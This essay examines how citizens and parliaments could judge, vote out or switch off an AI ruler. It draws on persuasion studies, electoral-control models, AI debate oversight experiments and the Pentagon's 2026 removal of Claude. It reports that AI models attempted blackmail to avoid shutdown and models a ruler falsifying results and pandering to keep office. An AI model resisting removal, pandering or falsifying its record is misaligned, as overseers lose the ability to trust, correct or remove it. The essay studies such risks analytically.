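Courts can annul an AI ruler's unlawful decisions, but parliaments and voters must judge whether its lawful ones are wise. If the ruler that ended insulation grants in a coastal town forecasts floods better than any hydrologist, residents could still judge it by the reasons it gives, the results of its decisions, or the opinion of someone they trust. Patients judge surgeons in all of these ways without being able to operate. But an AI ruler might also compile the statistics used to judge it, whereas a surgeon doesn't compile the hospital's death statistics.

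### Reasons from a better arguer

A resident who can't check a flood model can still ask whether the case for it is convincing. That helps only if sound cases tend to convince people more than unsound ones, and a skilled enough advocate can make an unsound case just as convincing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person arguing for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters'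 performance. In a separate experiment with real money, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and how strongly listeners suspected their partner of making things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much of what they heard was false. Being convinced by an AI ruler is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

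The effect also fades. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But these people had talked to a stranger for a quarter of an hour, whereas an AI ruler that ran a public services portal could talk to citizens every week. A parliament could at least set the terms of its hearings, for example by limiting each answer to a page and allowing a day to check it. That should remove some of the AI's advantage, though a false claim would still look like a true one.

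### What a good year proves

Results seem harder to fake than arguments. Suppose a good ruler delivers a good year with probability 0.7 and a poor ruler with probability 0.5, and a voter starts out thinking the two equally likely. After one good year, the probability that the ruler is good is

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.58

Suppose a good ruler has a 70% chance of a good year, a poor ruler has a 50% chance, and a voter initially thinks the ruler is equally likely to be either. Each good year multiplies the odds that the ruler is good by 1.4 (0.7 ÷ 0.5), and each bad year multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5). The voter would need nine good years in a row to be 95% sure that the ruler is good, and a good ruler has a 4% chance of achieving that. If voters kept any ruler who had at least three good years in a four-year term, they would dismiss 35% of the good rulers and keep 31%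 of the poor ones.

This assumes that voters can tell good years from bad ones. If the ruler can make every year look good, a good-looking year is equally likely under either kind of ruler, and the voter's belief stays at 0.5 however long the ruler governs. A poor ruler who disguises only two of every five bad years will appear to have good years 70% of the time, the same rate as an honest good ruler.

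Human governments have manipulated statistics too, but they need help from statisticians, who sometimes reveal it. An AI ruler might process the benefit claims, compile the poverty figures and answer the public's questions about them itself. Sætra's proposal to judge an AI technocracy by its results would then fail, unless someone outside the ruler's control measured those results.

### What voters reward

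Retrospective voting means rewarding or punishing a government for what happened while it was in office. There is good evidence that people vote this way, and some evidence that they do it badly.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending in 3,141 US counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on disaster preparedness. Yet they estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. They suggest several explanations: relief mostly reaches people as a payment, while preparedness is often something shared, such as flood protection; the benefits of preparedness may arrive after the president has left office; and nobody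 can observe the damage it prevents.

An AI ruler that aimed for public approval could learn the same lesson from the same data and let the sea walls crumble.

Voters may be less short-sighted than this suggests. A national survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public as interested in preparedness as in relief. Both results could be true, since people may value a sea wall when a survey mentions it but not know on election day whether anyone has repaired it. If so, giving voters better information would help more than making them less short-sighted.

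In *Blind Retrospection*, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. Sharks killed several people off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, and Achen and Bartels calculated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach communities by about ten percentage points, as Bunk, a history site, recounts.

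Two critics, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, then looked at every fatal shark attack in US history and found little sign that such attacks hurt presidents in elections. By their account, quoted in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), both sides now agree that Achen and Bartels "would not expect" a typical shark attack to affect a presidential election, and that their claim concerns only New Jersey in 1916. That case is still in dispute. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returns to it and says recent studies of such "irrelevant events" reach contrasting conclusions.

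Punishing a government after a flood can be rational, because a flood can reveal that nobody maintained the defences. The shark attacks are weak evidence that voters punish governments at random. The evidence from disaster spending is stronger, and it suggests that voters reward what they can see, which is more relevant to an AI ruler.

### When elections make an expert pander

A ruler that knows what voters reward may choose the option that looks right to them even when another is better. Economists call this pandering, and Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole built a simple model of it in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004).

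In each of two periods, someone has to choose between two actions. The public thinks one of them is better and is right with probability p, which is above one half. An official knows which is better. With probability π she shares the public's aims, and otherwise she wants the opposite. Voters decide after the first period whether to keep her if she is a "politician", but she stays regardless if she is a "judge".

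Suppose officials care more about staying in office than about getting their way on the first decision, and voters can't find out before the election whether that decision was right. Every politician then picks the popular action, even when she shares the public's aims and knows that it is a mistake. Voters re-elect her and have learned nothing about her. Over the two periods, the average number of right decisions is

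direct vote by the public = 2p

politician who panders = p + π

judge = 2π

If p is 0.6 and π is 0.7, the totals are 1.2 for the public deciding for itself, 1.3 for the pandering politician and 1.4 for the judge, so the judge does best. If p is 0.8, they are 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4, so the public should decide for itself. The pandering politician is never the best choice, because she contributes no expertise in the first period and faces no election in the second.

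Elections do better when officials care less about keeping their jobs. A politician then does what she wants in the first period, and voters can remove some of those who seem to want the wrong things. With p at 0.6 and π at 0.7, this raises the average to 1.44, slightly above the judge's 1.4.

They do better still when results show quickly. When an official values staying in office twice as much as getting her way on the first decision, universal pandering is possible only if voters have less than a 25% chance of learning before the election whether she was right. If the chance is above 50%, even an official with the wrong aims does the right thing in the first period, for fear of being found out, and the average rises to 1.7.

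Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts reached a related result in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), where voters try to judge the executive's competence. The executive panders under some conditions, but under others can gain votes by choosing an unpopular policy that is right. Sometimes the executive even has an incentive to choose an unpopular policy that is wrong, because it looks like leadership. One of their examples, which Snyder (2011) recounts, is Earl Warren, the governor of California. Warren denounced a loyalty oath for university staff, but seven months later, facing re-election in 1950, he championed one for all state employees. His later writings show that he knew the second oath was likely to be ineffective.

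Some evidence suggests that real presidents behave this way. Canes-Wrone and Shotts studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, they found that presidents whose approval was well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. Those in between presumably had the most to gain from pleasing people.

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which reward answers that look right to the rater. An AI ruler trained this way could pander to citizens even if it had no wish to stay in office.

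In Maskin and Tirole's model, an unaccountable decision-maker is preferable when the public knows little about the right answer, when that answer is hard to find out, when results are slow to appear, or when the majority is likely to do serious harm to a minority. All these conditions could apply to flood planning, and a supporter of AI rule could cite the model with some justification.

However, the judge does better than a direct vote only if π, the probability that an official shares the public's aims, is higher than p, the probability that the public is right. Nobody knows π for an AI ruler. If it were 0.5 and p were still 0.6, the judge would average 1.0 right decisions and the public 1.2. The model also limits the harm an official with the wrong aims can do, because the official makes only two decisions, each between two options. A real ruler could invent a third option that is worse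 than both. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials should have less discretion than elected ones and should not make the most important decisions. Their model therefore gives some support to giving an AI system a narrow technical job, but very little to giving one general authority over policy.

### Rivals, auditors and debates

Maskin and Tirole also suggest improving elections by setting up an independent body that reports on how officials performed but makes no decisions itself. They think it should not be elected, since an elected monitor might pander too. The monitor must also be accurate. Shotts and Scott Ashworth found in 2010 that unbiased but fallible media can increase pandering, because an official may avoid a policy that is right but unpopular if a mistaken report could end her career. A fallible auditor of an AI ruler might have the same effect.

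The auditor, like a court's expert, might have to be another AI system, and the residents would then need a reason to believe it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can judge an AI's claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In experiments with 507 people, the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false claim about one of these topics. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning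 a single AI adviser, which argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others, did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Debate therefore helps, but these judges were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. The debaters also had to keep each turn under 100 words, which limited their ability to make the large number of claims that made AI so persuasive in Hackenburg's experiments.

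*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with a single adviser, many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An AI ruler that explains its own decisions, with nobody to contradict it, has the same opportunity to obscure evidence.

Weaker AI models could judge far more decisions than people could, but debate helps them less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, outnumbered judges gave up a correct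 answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A parliament that wants several AI auditors should therefore buy them from more than one supplier.

A single criticism may help a weak judge almost as much as a full debate. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one AI model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions. The critic made no difference where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors, or where the judge summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first criticism.

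Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreement together, and the weakest AI judge did 6.3% better than it did with a debate. Stronger judges did slightly worse. Most citizens would be weak judges compared with a very capable ruler, which is a point in favour of cooperation. But if both advisers wanted to mislead the public, cooperating would make it easier.

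In the coastal town's case, these results suggest that Parliament could take the fairly modest step of giving a rival system the ruler's data and asking for its single best objection. If the objection were that the forecast ignored a tide gauge in the harbour, a resident could check the gauge's records without understanding the rest of the model.

### Mathematics has a checker

Elasky and colleagues chose problems whose answers a computer can verify, and they leave open whether their findings apply to subjects where it can't. Mathematics shows how much computer verification matters. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous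 problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

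People could accept the proof without reading 17 million lines or trusting Claude, as long as they trusted the checking program and confirmed that the statement it had checked was the Riemann hypothesis. Doing that is much easier than finding the proof, so in this field people can safely rely on a system far better than they are.

No program can check a policy in this way. A computer could confirm that the ruler added up the costs correctly and treated two towns with the same risk alike, but it could not confirm the ruler's predictions about how far the sea will rise and whether residents will find homes elsewhere. Nor could it confirm that the money saved is worth the loss of the town, because that depends on what people value.

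Citizens can still gain some reason to trust the ruler by checking its predictions. The town has to wait 20 years to see whether the ruler was right about the houses, but it can compare the ruler's forecasts of next winter's tides with what happens. A good record on short-term forecasts is evidence that the long-term ones are reliable if both depend on the same skill, though the evidence is weaker if the ruler knows that people are checking only the short-term ones.

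### Judging only one's own life

Perhaps citizens can judge a ruler without assessing its policies. The philosopher John Dewey observed in 1927 that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. The political scientist Morris Fiorina made much the same point about elections, writing that retrospective voters "need only calculate the changes in their own welfare" (quoted by the Aspen Institute).

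This is a good reply to the worry about expertise. A homeowner knows whether her house is cold, and no number of claims is likely to persuade her that it is warm. Her knowledge doesn't become less reliable as the ruler becomes more capable. Knowledge of this kind may be all the public needs to judge a ruler on long queues, high bills and damp bedrooms.

Judging a ruler by the results people see in their own lives works badly for slow harms. For decades, builders insulated homes and pipes with asbestos. It kept people warm, and the diseases it causes usually take 20 years or more to appear. If a government had paid for the insulation, someone who voted on the state of her own house would have been pleased with that government through at least five elections.

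It is also hard to judge from experience how well a ruler prevents rare disasters. If a careful ruler keeps the yearly risk of a catastrophic flood at 1% and a careless one lets it rise to 2%, the chance of ten years without a flood is 90% under the first and 82% under the second. After ten years without a flood, a voter who began at even odds would be only 53% sure that the ruler was careful.

Other harms are invisible to the people who suffer them. The homeowner whom the grant scorer marked down for applying late on a Sunday knows her house is cold, but she doesn't know the ruler treated her unfairly, because the pattern shows up only across thousands of applications. Someone whose life is comfortable under an AI ruler also can't tell how much better it would have been under another.

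Finding such harms requires records that cover many people and are kept by someone outside the ruler's control. In 1964 the physician Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported on 632 American insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. Cancer of the lung or its lining had killed 45 of them, compared with the six or seven the researchers would have expected. No worker could have discovered this from his own health. Selikoff's team used the records of the men's union, which the asbestos companies did not control.

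## Whether an AI ruler can be voted out

Records like the union's can show voters that a ruler is harming them, but voters also need an election that can stop the harm. Elections can control a ruler in two ways. Under sanctioning, the ruler governs well because it expects voters to dismiss it otherwise. Under selection, voters replace a bad ruler with a better one, whether or not either ruler fears dismissal. Political scientists developed both ideas for human politicians, and both run into problems when applied to an AI ruler.

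### Working to keep the job

In *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), John Ferejohn set out the standard model of sanctioning. Voters ignore campaign promises, because nothing forces a politician to keep them, and judge only results. All politicians are equally able and equally selfish. In each term the incumbent learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how much effort to make:

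result = effort × conditions

Voters see the result but not the incumbent's effort or the conditions. They re-elect the incumbent if the result reaches a threshold. The incumbent never does more than is needed to reach it, and doesn't try at all when reaching it would take more effort than the office is worth.

Suppose conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and keeping office is worth 8 units of effort. If voters demand a result of 4, the incumbent delivers whenever conditions are 0.5 or better, which is half the time, so the result averages 2. Demanding 6 would lower the average to 1.5, because the incumbent would give up too often. Demanding 2 would also lower it to 1.5, because the incumbent would have too easy a time. If office is worth B,

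best threshold = B ÷ 2

average result = B ÷ 4

If office is worth nothing to the incumbent, voters get nothing, whatever they demand.

This calculation treats B as fixed, but B depends on how demanding voters will be later. Ferejohn concluded that voters should always keep the same threshold, but Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a mistake in the proof. A strict threshold in later terms makes office less valuable, which reduces the incumbent's effort now. Voters therefore do better to start with a strict threshold and relax it over time. In one version of the model, the chance of re-election starts at 50% and rises towards about 68%. Ferejohn's finding that voters have more control when office is worth more still holds under some assumptions.

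Real voters seem to judge governments by something like a threshold. *Democracy and government performance*, a study of English local councils from 2001 to 2007, found that voters responded to the difference between poor services and at least middling ones, but not to finer differences.

In Ferejohn's model, voters also lose control of an incumbent if each judges only by what she herself has received. Suppose an incumbent needs the votes of two out of three homeowners, who demand grants of £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000. The incumbent pays the two who demand least. The third then does better by cutting her demand to £3,900, the homeowner she displaces undercuts her in turn, and the bidding continues until nobody demands anything. Voters regain control if they agree to judge the incumbent by a shared figure, such as the number of cold homes in the country. They would need that agreement more under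 an AI ruler, because a human government can usually favour voters only by broad group, such as town or age, whereas a system that handles every grant application could favour individual households.

### A ruler that wants to stay

If an AI ruler places no value on holding office (B = 0), an approaching election will not improve its work. It may still govern well, but only because of how its developers built it.

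Developers could instead train a system to value staying in power. It would then have a reason to satisfy voters, but also to stay in power by other means. The incumbent in Ferejohn's model cannot cheat. Suppose an AI ruler could secure re-election by falsifying the results, and that this took 5 units of effort. With office worth 8 and a threshold of 4, honest work would take less effort than cheating only when conditions were better than 0.8, so the ruler would cheat in four terms out of five. Voters could be certain of preventing cheating only by making it take more effort than the office is worth. Raising the value of office therefore produces more honest work only if the safeguards against cheating are strengthened to match.

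Human politicians can also refuse to give up power, and some have cancelled elections. But a president who ignores an election result needs soldiers, clerks and judges to cooperate, and some may refuse. An AI ruler that already did the clerks' work would need fewer people to cooperate. AI models have attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown in experiments, which gives some reason to worry that an AI ruler would resist removal.

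A government could leave the system indifferent to being voted out and give its supplier a stake in the result. A supplier that lost its contract whenever voters rejected the system would have a reason to build a better one, but also to lobby ministers, flatter voters and make its product hard to replace. This is still better than giving the system itself that stake, because courts can punish a company's owners and managers for cheating.

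### Choosing a better ruler

James Fearon argued in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) that voters mainly use elections to select good politicians. By election day the incumbent's term is over, and a voter who expects the challenger to govern better has no reason to reward the incumbent for meeting a performance threshold. Even small differences between candidates can therefore undermine the threat of dismissal that Ferejohn's voters rely on. Fearon also noted that people distrust politicians who seem too eager for office, and that many support term limits. Both attitudes would be odd if voters relied on the fear of dismissal, since a politician in a final term has no election to fear.

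On this view, a system that is indifferent to holding office is not a problem and may even be attractive. Selection might also work better with AI than with people. Voters can't see how a rival minister would have handled last winter's grant applications, but auditors could run a rival AI system on the same files and publish its decisions before the vote. The comparison would be fair only if the rival system had not been trained on those files.

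Voters also need an alternative that differs from the incumbent. Suppose 30% of the available models have a serious fault in the way they score old houses. Voters who dismiss a faulty ruler have a 70% chance of getting a sound one if the challenger uses an unrelated model, and no chance if every party uses the same model. An election between parties with the same model could still settle priorities, such as whether the model should favour farmhouses or city flats, but it couldn't remove the fault. It also wouldn't worry the supplier, who would be paid whoever won. Ferejohn assumed that challengers do not collude with the incumbent, but parties that share a supplier can produce much the same effect as collusion without conspiring.

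A defeated system might also return under a new version number. Ferejohn found that voters have less control when a defeated incumbent is likely to return, as in a two-party system, because defeat is then a lighter penalty. Human politicians usually wait years for another chance, but a supplier could offer a renamed model within a week. The law could treat the new version as the same candidate until independent testers confirm that it decides the disputed cases differently. Banning every successor would go too far, since a new version may have corrected the fault that voters objected to.

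### AI candidates so far

*Synthetic political actors* (Malý, Sandri and Barberà, 2026) compares ten AI candidates and parties. It gives the number of national contexts as eight, although the ten cases it lists come from nine countries.

| Candidate or party | Who the project presented as the political actor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Anno (Japan) | Takahiro Anno, with an AI replica | 154,638 votes for governor of Tokyo, 5th of 56 |
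| AI Mayor (Japan) | The AI, with Michihito Matsuda as proxy | 2,761 votes for governor of Tokyo, 17th of 56 |
| AI Steve (UK) | Steve Endacott, with an AI replica | 179 votes, last of 8 |
| VIC (US) | The AI and Victor Miller together | 327 votes for mayor, 4th of 6 |
| Lex AI (Brazil) | The AI and Pedro Markun together | 627 votes, not elected |
| Leader Lars (Denmark) | The AI | Too few signatures to reach the ballot |
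| Olof Palme (Sweden) | The AI, named after a former prime minister | No result by April 2026 |
| Wiktoria Cukt 2.0 (Poland) | The AI | Unofficial, symbolic candidacy |
| Koneälypuolue (Finland) | The AI | No confirmed candidacy |
| Parker Politics (New Zealand) | The AI | No confirmed candidacy |

The middle column describes how each project presented itself. Even where the AI was supposedly in charge, people designed it and controlled its settings. Several of them were artists who were more interested in provoking an argument about democracy than in winning a seat.

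Electoral law in most democracies assumes that candidates are human, so an AI candidate needs a person to stand for it. Matsuda and Miller each openly stood for one. Colombia came closer to an exception on 8 March 2026, when an AI candidate appeared on the ballot paper for Indigenous seats in Congress (Acosta 2026, *‘Gaitana IA’*). *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Carlos Redondo, a member of the Zenú community, built the bot to challenge sitting politicians. It won fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2% of the vote for the Indigenous seat.

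Acosta takes this result as a sign that many people remain sceptical of AI candidates. That may be right, but obscure candidates of every kind do badly, and most of these projects had no members, no office and no registered party.

The main exception is Team Mirai, the party that grew out of Anno's campaign. Malý and colleagues report that it won a seat in Japan's upper house in 2025 and 11 in the lower house in 2026, with about 3.8 million votes. Anno had used AI to gather voters' concerns on a large scale, but people still made the decisions. His party's success is therefore evidence that voters will accept politicians who use AI, but little evidence of whether they would accept an AI ruler.

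None of these cases tests whether voters can remove an AI ruler. If VIC had won, Miller would have held the office. Voters could have dismissed him at the next election, but another candidate could then have run as VIC's proxy. Miller could also have stopped following VIC once in office. Malý and colleagues describe this as ambiguity about who is delegating to whom: the designers hold the real control but stay out of sight, while the persona citizens talk to has no legal accountability.

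### What a vote could decide

Parties could propose rival goals for an AI system that stays in place, rather than put forward different systems as candidates. People could then vote on what they want without having to compare models. But when results are bad, such as when homes stay cold, the goal may be wrong or the system may be pursuing it badly. Voters who can change only the goal might change it at several elections without fixing a fault in the system.

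Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think a language model's summary of what the public wants can help people find common ground but should not bind them. They argue that the public has no single will to discover, so every summary depends on its designers' choices. Their argument is a reason not to replace a vote on goals with such a summary, even if the model interviews everyone. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. A summary also cannot dismiss the ruler who commissioned it.

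A referendum on AI rule itself would come closest to Popper's test. Countries sometimes vote on how they are governed. New Zealanders, for example, replaced their electoral system by referendum in 1993 and voted to keep the new one in 2011. Citizens would need a way to call such a vote without the consent of the ruler or of ministers who depended on it. Even then, someone who objected only to the grant scorer would have to vote against every other use of AI in government as well.

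Recall votes are quicker and more specific. Californians can force a mid-term vote on their governor by collecting signatures equal to 12% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and they removed Gray Davis this way in 2003. Voters choose a replacement on the same ballot. A recall law for AI systems would also need to let voters choose a replacement, and people outside the system would have to count the signatures.

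Parliament can act quickly, and can question ministers and engineers first. But a vote of no confidence normally removes the whole government, so it doesn't suit deputies who want to remove only an AI minister, such as Albania's Diella. A legislature could create a separate vote that ends one system's authority. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, as it did in 1982 when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. The same rule for an AI ruler would prevent a gap in government, but parliament could not remove the AI if there were no one to replace it. A safer rule would name in advance who takes over, such as caseworkers for grant decisions.

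### Whether electing the humans is enough

These mechanisms may seem unnecessary if voters can already dismiss the officials who deploy the system. Those officials usually want to keep their jobs, parliament can question them, and courts can punish them. Dismissing them requires no new kind of election.

Ferejohn's model can be extended to show when this works. Suppose the minister governs through an AI system and can change only part of what it does:

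result = effort × influence × conditions

When the minister's effort has its full effect, an office worth 8 units of effort gives voters an average result of 2, as before. If the effort has only a tenth of that effect, the best threshold falls from 4 to 0.4 and the average result to 0.2. The minister fears dismissal as much as ever, but that fear now does little to improve results. Voters could dismiss one minister after another without changing the results much.

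Electing different people has a similar limit. It changes the system only if some party proposes to change it, and voters weigh so many other issues that they may keep a government despite its software, as Dutch voters did after the childcare benefits affair.

Separate votes on AI systems would let people keep a government and reject its software, but they would also give ministers an excuse. If voters had approved a housing ministry's scoring system in a referendum, the minister could tell a committee that the public had chosen it, even if most voters didn't know how it worked. When a system advises officials, or they can easily replace its recommendations, it seems better to avoid the separate vote and hold the minister responsible for everything.

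That arrangement is inadequate for a system with general authority over policy, because the officials may have little influence over it. Parliament would then need its own power to end the system's authority, and voters would need at least one party prepared to use that power. Voters could find out whether a party is prepared by asking each one before the election what it would change in the system and which staff would make the change.

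## Switching off an AI system that the state depends on

A party that gives a good answer may still find, once in office, that it can't switch the system off. Legal authority is only part of removability. Someone also has to know where the system runs, be able to disconnect it, and have a substitute ready with staff who can do the work. And the people in charge have to want the change enough to put up with the disruption. If any one of these is missing, the system can stay on, as the insulation grant scorer shows:

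| What people need | Why the scorer stays on if only this is missing |
|---|---|
| Legal authority to end its use | A statute requires the department to use the scorer, and parliament is not sitting |
| Knowledge of where it runs | The department stops using it, but the tax office has been copying the scores into its own fraud checks |
| Technical ability to disconnect it | The payments software won't release money without a score |
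| A substitute | Nobody has written down rules that caseworkers could apply instead |
| Staff who can do the work | The written rules exist, but the caseworkers who knew how to apply them have left |
| Political will | Everything is ready, but the minister fears a backlog before the election |

If each of the six had a 90% chance of being in place, and the chances were independent, the chance of having all six would be 53%. In practice the six affect each other. A minister will be more willing to order a shutdown if a substitute is ready, and a department that never expects to switch off its system has little reason to keep the staff who could replace it.

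### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Defense Department tested most of this in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems. Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the military's classified networks, where it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes it as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons. Claude was therefore an adviser, which should have made it easier to remove than an AI ruler.

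The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and, in the same announcement, said the company would keep supplying the department for up to six months.

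Many civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models within days. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

The Defense Department had built much more around Claude. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the military was still using it in the war with Iran in March. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, estimated that it would take more than a month just to start moving off Anthropic's tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

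A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool. Air Force Times (2026) reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, and that the head of another contractor thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

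The department also had to find every place where Claude was running, which could be complicated. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know which of its applications rely on Claude, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

Some of the people who had to carry out Hegseth's order lacked his political will. A Pentagon technologist told reporters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. Exemptions also allowed delay. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a memo that let a unit apply to keep Claude past the deadline for critical work if it had no viable alternative. Such exemptions are understandable during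 a war, but they mean that the units most dependent on a system are the most likely to keep it.

The deadline moved too. Hegseth's announcement allowed six months, until 27 August. The memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo on 2 April restarted the count, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until 21 May. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The removal reportedly ended in early October, just after the last deadline and a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

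It is less clear when the military stopped using Claude in Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", without giving a date. But Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. Only three days earlier, Stanley had estimated that the move away from the tools used in Iran was more than a month off. The services may have stopped at different times.

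Courts disagreed about the supply-chain label. In August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one. That case concerned a different statute, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists Anthropic's request for a rehearing as still pending in November. Even the California judge accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier, so the difficulty of dropping Claude did not come from a lack of authority.

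The lawsuits also raised the question of who else could switch a system off. The department argued that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the California judge found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The appeals court's majority still worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The risk is greater for a ministry that uses a model running on the supplier's computers, because the supplier can cut off access. A state's own officials need to be able to switch a system off without the supplier having the same power.

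The department replaced one AI supplier with others, which is much easier than doing without AI. OpenAI and xAI took over much of the work, and Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Seven months is probably close to a best case, because the department had determined leaders, a huge budget and several rival products.

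It was also removing a tool that many users liked. A harmful system may have just as many defenders, because its users are often not the people it harms. The grant scorer, for example, saves time for caseworkers, while the harm falls on homeowners who go without insulation.

### When removal stops paying

Suppose that switching off the grant scorer would avoid £100 million of harm to homeowners, and that each month of the changeover would cost £20 million in late grants and extra work. Removal pays only if

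harm avoided > monthly cost of disruption × months of transition

If the department has kept most of its caseworkers, the transition takes three months and costs £60 million, so removal leaves the public £40 million better off. If it cut those jobs once the scorer was working, it has to recruit and train people first, so the transition takes 12 months and costs £240 million. Removal then leaves the public £140 million worse off. A sensible government would therefore keep a system that it would have removed before the cuts, even though the system is just as harmful.

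Removing the scorer is worthwhile only if the transition takes less than five months. If it would take three months now and each year of staff cuts adds another month, removal stops being worthwhile after two years. This can happen without any minister deciding to make the scorer permanent, and the only visible effect is a smaller wage bill.

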